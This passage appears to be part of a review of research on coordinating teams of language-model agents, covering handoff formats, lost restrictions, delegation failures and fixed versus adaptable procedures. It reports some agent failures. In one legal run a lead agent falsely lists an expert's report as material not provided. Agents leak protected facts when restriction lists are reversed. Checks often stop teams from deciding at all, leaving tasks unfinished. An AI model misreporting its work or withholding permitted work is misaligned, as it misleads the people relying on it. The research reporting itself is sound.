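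The handoff was free text, JSON (a common format with named fields) or a checkable list. Each item on the list quoted the request and restated the requirement as a rule software could test. In another version, the researchers supplied a perfect list. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Share of 48 tasks (%) | Broke a requirement | Met all requirements | No decision |
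|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| JSON | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0 |
| JSON, checked by a model | 18.8 | 35.4 | 45.8 |
| List, checked by software | 14.6 | 47.9 | 37.5 |
| Perfect list, checked by software | 0 | 60.4 | 39.6 |

Switching from free text to JSON prevented only three bad decisions in 48 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checks prevented many more, but mostly by stopping the team from making a decision at all. A company might prefer a refusal to a wrongly granted permission, but a refusal still leaves the task unfinished.

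The perfect list eliminated requirement violations, so the violations that remained with the agent-written list came from how the agent wrote it. That list captured about 85% of the requirements, and software can't enforce a requirement that isn't on the list.

JSON helped more when another model shortened the handoff to 120 words on the way. Broken requirements rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with JSON. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a study of messages that pass through several agents, also found that JSON messages with fixed field names drifted less, although rigid formats had a drawback too.

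The results also depend on the model. With JSON and no check, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of tasks and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. With a digitally signed version of the software-checked list, the rates were higher, at 11.1% and 16.7%. These results suggest that a format that helps a weak model may not help a better one, though Chen and colleagues did not test the differences for significance.

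### Facts that lose their restrictions

A short handoff can preserve facts but lose the restrictions attached to them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, built 36 scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another. For example, the conversation might mention an appointment with an immigration lawyer and add that the final report must not include it. When GPT-5-mini had only 25 words for its summary, the facts scored 0.997 on a scale where 1 means fully preserved, but the restrictions scored 0.690, down from 0.954 without the tight limit. DeepSeek-R1-32B showed the same pattern.

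The researchers then gave the next agent a form that listed who was allowed to see each fact. When the lists were correct, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek revealed a protected fact in 48 tests. When the researchers reversed the lists, GPT-5-mini revealed a protected fact in 44 of the 48 tests and DeepSeek in 38, about as many as with no restriction. The form was the same both times, so the protection depended on the content of the lists.

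Explicit instructions in plain language worked nearly as well as the form. With a direct instruction not to disclose the fact, each model produced two exact leaks in 48 tests. With the vague advice to "use discretion", one model produced 35 and the other 24. A form might still help by making the sender state the restriction. But the correct lists came from Wang and colleagues' annotations, so the test doesn't show that an agent could fill in the form reliably.

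*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) shows that a handoff between agents can keep its structure while a rule in it weakens. When a model shortened handoffs but kept their structure, the restriction lost its force in 20 of 72 cases (27.8%), although no agent went on to take the forbidden action.

### Delegation between office roles

In an office workflow, an incomplete handoff can leave the next agent without the material it needs. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments and gave it 300 tasks. Agents could not use other departments' tools, so they had to delegate. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. On multi-stage workflows, it completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the whole tasks.

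These multi-stage workflows often failed at the last stage. Across the models, 77.3% of three-stage tasks were still correct after one stage, 61.4% after two and 24.5% at the end. About four in five teams that completed the first stage also completed the second, but only two in five of those completed the third. The last stage often required an agent to send an email, schedule a meeting and delegate the remaining work, and some failures there were unrelated to handoffs. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used the wrong calendar identifier.

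The results for the agent that maintains the company's knowledge base are clearer evidence that handoffs reduce success. It succeeded in 64.4% of its evaluations when it was the first agent in the task, but in only 46% when it was not. The tasks in the two groups differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the recorded runs show how a capable agent can fail because of what it receives.

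In some runs, the previous agent never delegated the work. In others, it delegated too early, for example by asking the testing agent to edit a file on a branch (a separate copy of the code) that did not exist yet. Sometimes it asked the knowledge-base agent to write an article but didn't pass on the text. Yu and colleagues describe that kind of handoff as "syntactically present but semantically incomplete". In one of these cases, the receiving agent asked for the missing text, but the delegating process ended without supplying it.

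### Teams whose members hold private information

A lead agent may also fail to request information because it doesn't know another agent has it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied over 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in which agents had separate files and could exchange information only through messages. The agents ran on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In some scenarios, such as negotiations, the agents had opposing interests, but in the legal and customer-service scenarios they shared a goal.

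Lead agents had a directory of their colleagues but contacted them mainly when the task stated which documents those colleagues held. In one legal task, the lead's memo had an entry for material "not reviewed because not provided", and it falsely listed an expert's report there. Another agent had the report, but the lead had contacted nobody.

Agents also sometimes failed to pass on information they had obtained. In a customer-service run, the coordinator received the legal department's decision, including a 7% cap on price increases at renewal, but never sent it to the agent responsible for the customer's record. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent returned to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They sorted the failures into 20 types but did not measure how common each type was.

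Psychologists study a similar problem with hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, everyone in a group knows facts that favour a plausible but wrong choice, and each member also has a private clue. The right choice becomes clear only when they combine the clues. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models, and reports that groups of models fail in many of the same ways as human groups.

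Agents cannot solve information loss by sharing everything when some facts are confidential. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests whether agents share the right information with the right colleague in 160 scenarios with three to five roles. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1.

### Adding a missing connection

In a fixed workflow, an agent may have the right information but no way to send it to the agent that needs it. For instance, when a team plans a trip, the flight agent may find a route with a stop in a third country. If the visa agent never sees the route, the final itinerary may omit a transit visa. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for such gaps after the team has finished. The software adds one connection, sends the missing evidence along it and reruns the affected agents. A trained model then decides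 whether to keep the new answer.

Of 28,560 possible connections, only 613 (2.1%) carried a fact that the receiver lacked and then used. In 315 of these cases, the workflow had never connected the two agents. In the other 298, they were connected through intermediate agents, but the fact had disappeared as one agent after another rewrote it.

A better form could help with the 298 lost in rewriting if it had a field for the fact, but it can't help when one agent sends the other no message. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also points to rewriting as a source of loss. All six models in that study lost knowledge at handoffs, mostly when an agent summarised an earlier summary instead of the original evidence.

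On 230 tasks that required web tools, the added connections raised the team's score from 63.5% to 68.6%. Gong and colleagues also tested a rerun without any new message, which scored 66.7%. More than three fifths of the gain therefore came from trying again and choosing between the answers. The message added about two percentage points, which was statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues did not test such a rerun, so their repair rates may include a similar benefit from extra attempts.

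Adding every possible connection at once raised the score to 65.1% but lowered the share of requests that the team answered completely from 39.6% to 34.4%. The extra messages sometimes replaced correct answers.

### Matching the remedy to the loss

A fixed format can prevent omissions that its designer foresees by requiring the sender to name the platform, the functions, the restrictions on a fact or the files it couldn't find. In the delegated web searches that Stojanovska and colleagues studied, a lead agent may never learn that a search failed unless the searching agent reports it. A required field for failed searches would address that. But an agent can fill in a required field wrongly, as the lawyer agent did with its list of missing documents.

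Questions help when the receiver notices that something is unclear and the sender is still there to answer. ChatDev's rule that an assistant should ask before answering works this way. The coder in the duplicates example had no reason to ask, because "remove all duplicates" seemed clear. Agents also ask too rarely when they should be in doubt. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incompletely specified tasks, found that they seldom asked for clarification when the limits on what they may do were unclear. The paper recommends that users state those limits before delegating, but it did not test this advice.

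Access to the original request or evidence helps when the sender doesn't realise that a detail matters, because the receiver depends less on the sender's judgment of what it needs. Bu and colleagues' maths teams recovered much of their lost accuracy once every agent could read the problem. But access doesn't ensure that an agent uses what it can read. MetaGPT's engineer, for example, often ignored the architect's file structure. An agent may also reject correct information. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, a searching agent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the lead agent decided that the date was wrong.

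When a field contains the wrong meaning, someone has to check it against the request or the results. Lyu and colleagues' monitor does this partly by adding examples, but it can repeat the planner's misunderstanding if it relies on the plan. A format could at least require each plan to include an input and its expected output, taken from the user's request where possible. For the duplicates problem, the planner would have had to decide whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4] or [1, 2, 3, 4]. If it chose correctly, running the code on that list would reveal the coder's mistake.

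## Do fixed procedures coordinate agents better than adaptable ones?

MetaGPT's agents work in the same order whatever the user asks for, which makes the team predictable and easy to check. A company can confirm that every program went through testing, estimate what the next run will cost and look up which stage introduced an error.

The drawback of a fixed procedure is that its designer chose the stages before anyone knew what the task would involve. Suppose the architect's design for a chess program records only where the pieces stand. While writing the rule for castling, the engineer finds that the king and rook must not have moved earlier, so the program also has to store past moves. MetaGPT's team can't add a task for this and reopen the design, so the engineer has to work around the gap. An adaptable team can do both, and it can also skip a stage that adds nothing, such as a survey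 of competing chess programs. Supporters of adaptable teams hope to avoid losses like those in Shafin and colleagues' tests, where two of three models wrote fewer correct classes when they followed a fixed waterfall order.

### Assigned and self-chosen tasks

In the freest kind of team, agents pick their own tasks and settle clashes by messaging each other. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues compared this arrangement with fixed assignments in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (March 2026). They gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming subtasks, such as the functions of a maths library. In one experiment they divided the subtasks among the agents beforehand, and in the other the agents chose for themselves. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

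The researchers also varied how many subtasks depended on earlier ones, because extra agents can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the greatest possible speedup:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents can do at the same time, and *s* is the number of agents. Five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if *p* is 90%, 1.7 times as fast if *p* is 50%, and 1.2 times as fast if *p* is 20%.

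| Median | Assigned beforehand | Self-chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the run | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, replaced files teammates had finished, and started functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything.

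The one advantage of adaptable teams was that a slow agent delayed the others less, since a faster agent could take over its unfinished work. Part of this advantage may come from the unproductive rounds, in which agents only exchanged messages and so probably all finished quickly. The advantage saved about a second per round, which did not make up for the conflicts.

However, the set-up favoured fixed assignments. The researchers had already divided the work into 20 pieces, listed the dependencies between them and supplied a test for each, so the agents had little to discover. The team also did no work to produce the assignment. The experiment therefore shows that a correct plan from outside works better than negotiation among equals. An agent that has to write the plan itself needs time to do so and may get it wrong.

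### LATTE's shared graph of tasks

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, May 2026) describes LATTE (Language Agent Teams for Task Evolution), which is designed to combine clear assignments with a plan that can change. One lead agent and four workers share a graph of tasks, where a link between two tasks means that one must finish before the other can start. Agents change the graph through seven actions.

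| Action | Who can take it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | Adds a task and lists the tasks it depends on |
| Assign | Lead | Gives a waiting task to a worker |
| Claim | Worker | Takes a task that is ready to start |
| Complete | Worker | Marks the worker's own task as done |
| Release | Lead | Takes back a stalled task so that another worker can do it |
| Close | Lead | Marks a task as done without the worker's signal |
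| Verify | Lead | Adds a task to check finished work |

For a chess program, the lead might begin with a task for storing the board and two tasks that depend on it, one for the movement rules and one for typed commands. Once a worker completes the board, idle workers can claim the other two without waiting for the lead. If two workers claim the same task in one round, the software gives it to the one whose request it handles first and sends the other an error. The worker on the movement rules may notice that castling needs a record of past moves and add a task for it. The software rejects any addition that would make tasks depend on each other in a circle. If a worker does nothing for four rounds, the software alerts the lead, which can release the task.

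The lead has less control than the paper's description suggests. Mieczkowski and colleagues write that the lead accepts or rejects the changes workers propose, but in their published algorithm the software applies the agents' changes directly. Their formal definition of Verify also adds a check without making later tasks wait for the result, although according to the lead's instructions, those tasks will wait.

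The researchers tested LATTE on three tasks: finding patterns in 400 employee records with cryptic column names, fixing eight planted bugs, and extending a text-processing library. They compared it with MetaGPT and three other kinds of team. In the leader-run team, a lead directed the workers by broadcasting messages, without a task graph. The frozen-plan team used LATTE's graph but could not change it after the planning stage. The leaderless team consisted of equal agents. Every team had five members and did each task ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2, for 300 runs in all.

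| | LATTE | Leader-run | Frozen plan | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all tasks | 80% | 70% | 58% | 34% |
| Data analysis | 96% | 94% | 88% | 75% |
| Debugging | 100% | 90% | 44% | 32% |
| Extending the library | 40% | 23% | 40% | 6% |
| Tokens (thousands) | 148 | 379 | 297 | 397 |
| Minutes | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

LATTE used less than half the tokens of the leader-run team and MetaGPT. It was modestly more accurate than the leader-run team (p = 0.04). Its lead in accuracy over the team of equals, which scored 74%, could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

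The frozen plan did as well as LATTE on the library task, where the instructions listed every required function in advance. It did far worse on debugging, where agents had to run the tests to find out what was wrong. This fits the argument for adaptable teams, since a plan only needs to change if the work reveals something new.

But besides fixing the plan, the researchers stopped workers from claiming tasks and stopped the lead from reassigning stalled work or adding checks. The workers' instructions still included adding a follow-up task whenever tests failed, though the software no longer allowed it. These handicaps may explain some of the gap on debugging. Disabling only the addition of new tasks would better isolate the effect of a fixed plan.

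MetaGPT's low scores are weak evidence against fixed procedures in general. The researchers ran its 2023 code, which was built to write new programs, on tasks that included repairing and extending existing ones. MetaGPT's agents also save files where the architect's design puts them, which may not match the file paths the tests use.

### Ownership and conflicts in LATTE

LATTE reduced conflicts over files. Its agents overwrote each other's work 4.3 times per run, compared with 22.8 in leader-run teams and 35.4 in teams of equals. There were 1.0 cases per run of two agents editing the same function at once, compared with 8.5 in leader-run teams and 11.5 in teams of equals.

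Mieczkowski and colleagues don't give these figures for the frozen plan or MetaGPT, so the results don't show that LATTE prevents conflicts better than a fixed procedure. MetaGPT should have few conflicts of this kind, because one engineer agent writes all the program's files. The teams with many conflicts had no task graph, so their agents had to settle ownership and order through messages. LATTE was more procedural than those teams in this respect, so its advantage over them supports procedure as much as adaptability.

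LATTE gives up the most predictability in checking. The lead agent requested a verification task in only 19% of runs, usually difficult ones that took many rounds. Mieczkowski and colleagues consider this a sensible use of effort. But if the lead treats an unfinished chess program as complete, it has no reason to request a check, whereas a compulsory testing stage would run anyway.

### A new procedure for each task

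A team can also write a procedure for each task and then follow it to the end. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with ChatDev in *Think-on-Process*. Before each run, a language model chose the phases and their order. For a Tetris game, it might choose design, coding and testing, or add a review. ChatDev then followed that procedure, and the researchers recorded whether the resulting program compiled.

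Most of the procedures worked badly. Some put testing before coding, and others included invented phases such as "UsernameSet". The researchers kept the procedures that had succeeded at least 30% of the time, combined them into one description and added it to the model's prompt. With GPT-3.5, the success rate rose from 30% to 67% for games and from 18% to 46% for educational software. With GPT-4, the success rate in every category of software was at most 56% without the description and at least 78% with it.

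The experiment's baseline was a model that made up procedures without this description. The experiment did not include ChatDev's standard order, so it can't show that a procedure written for the task beats a fixed one. Compiling is also a low standard for success.

If anything, the results favour reusing what has already worked. The description helped by steering the model towards procedures with a good record. The researchers also raised the temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, from 0 to 0.2. The procedures became more diverse, and their success rate fell by 25.7%.

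### Leaders and speaking order in a crafting game

Imposed coordination can also do more harm than good. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, March 2026) tested this in a game where agents collected materials such as wood, stone and iron and crafted the tools needed for more valuable ones. Some materials also required several agents in the same place. The agents acted independently, followed a leader, or spoke in a fixed order before committing to their plans. The fixed speaking order is somewhat like a software procedure, though the setting is very different. The table gives average scores over five games.

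| | Independent | Leader | Fixed speaking order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, 3 agents | 146.8 | 39.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 6 agents | 86.8 | 141.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 3 agents | 30.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 6 agents | 32.6 | 50.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.4, 3 agents | 809.0 | 266.8 | 181.6 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 agents | 691.4 | 230.4 | 34.6 |

Yang and colleagues highlight the rise from 86.8 to 141.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and the fall from 809.0 to 266.8 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that a leader can help weaker models but hurts the strongest one. However, those two examples differ in both model and team size. A leader hurt GPT-5.4 at both team sizes, but it helped the weaker models in teams of six and hurt them in teams of three. Team size therefore seems to matter too, perhaps because six independent agents interfere with each other more often.

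Five games is also a very small sample. GPT-5.4-mini's gain of 55 points is smaller than the standard deviation of its scores with a leader (89.2). Llama 4 Scout's gain is more convincing because its scores varied much less from game to game.

Time spent talking explains part of GPT-5.4's decline, because each game had a real-time limit and agents that talked longer made fewer moves. With three agents, adding a leader reduced the number of moves by about a third and the score by two thirds. The late moves were probably worth the most, since by then the agents had the tools to collect valuable materials. A coding team without a deadline would use extra tokens on the same discussions instead of losing working time.

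The game also shows that a team can make fewer coordination errors and still achieve less. With six GPT-5.4 agents, the fixed speaking order eliminated attempts to collect materials without the necessary tools, but the average score fell by 95% because the agents waited for each other and tended to follow whoever spoke first.

### What developers of large teams changed

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has run much larger coding teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) reports that the company began with agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. As a result, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. When Cursor replaced the lock with a check that rejected outdated changes, the system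 became more robust, but the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe edits.

Cursor then divided the agents into planners that created tasks, workers that carried them out, and a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue. The company also removed the integrator role, which was meant to control quality and resolve conflicting edits but had become a bottleneck. Hundreds of these agents wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in about a week, though it was far from polished.

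Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor had added more rules by July. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicting edits themselves, but the July account describes them as bad at it because they either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. Cursor therefore had a neutral agent resolve the conflicts. Planners had to record design decisions in shared documents. Several reviewers examined the work with different amounts of background information, and the software blocked changes to overgrown files until another agent had split them up. One new rule loosened control by letting agents change core code outside their own task if they left a comment explaining why.

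Cursor had the old and new systems rebuild the SQLite database program from its 835-page manual, using four combinations of models. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it in the second hour, and the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

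Both systems had the same models and time limit, so this comparison is better evidence than a report that one system succeeded. But Cursor changed many rules at once, wrote its own version-control software (which stores and combines the agents' edits) and seems to have run each combination only once, so the comparison can't show which rule helped. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result.

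Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a team with much less structure in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). He had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler without a leader. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file for it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Each task had its own file, so the agents did not have to queue for a single lock. This may be why locks worked here and failed at Cursor, though the models and projects were also different.

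Tests largely replaced a leader, since each agent could pick a different failing test. That stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini changed the test rather than appointing a leader. An established compiler now handled most of the kernel's files, and each agent looked for bugs in a different part of the rest. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to block such changes.

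The finished compiler had 100,000 lines, could build Linux and cost just under $20,000. No second team used a different procedure for comparison. Lecture slides from UT Austin point out that the project demonstrates what agents can do but doesn't show that 16 agents should be the default. Agents in everyday use also do far less on their own. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in production took no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

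### The rules that adaptable teams keep

All three of these adaptable systems let the plan change but keep some rules about ownership and checking fixed. LATTE's agents decide what the tasks are, but each task has one owner and can't start before its prerequisites are done. Carlini's agents choose their own work but have to claim it and test it. Cursor lets the plan grow with the project but keeps planning, coding and review separate.

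Many of these rules also don't depend on an agent's memory. LATTE's software rejects a second claim on the same task, whereas Cursor's first agents could forget a lock. A fixed rule is more useful if software can enforce it, and software can enforce "one owner per task" more easily than "think about edge cases".

Teams can still fail when every task has an owner. Destefanis and Aste had teams write an eight-step invoice calculation in which one step had to pass on the tax unrounded and the next had to round all the figures at the end. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs, because one agent was responsible for both steps. In teams of eight, the steps belonged to different agents, and all ten runs failed because the agents discussed rounding but never settled it.

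Someone therefore has to be responsible for the agreements between tasks as well. Cursor has planners make the design decisions and doesn't allow two planners to decide the same question. An interface list like MetaGPT's could serve the same purpose for the invoice program if it stated where rounding takes place. An adaptable team can use such a list too, if the team can revise it when they find a mistake during the work.

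Other fixed rules help only with some kinds of work. Destefanis and Aste also required teams to coordinate through shared files instead of direct messages. When each agent held part of one specification, this rule cut the output tokens of eight-agent teams by about 42%, because an agent could write something once for everyone to read. When the agents worked in a chain and already passed their results in files, the rule increased output tokens by about 10%.
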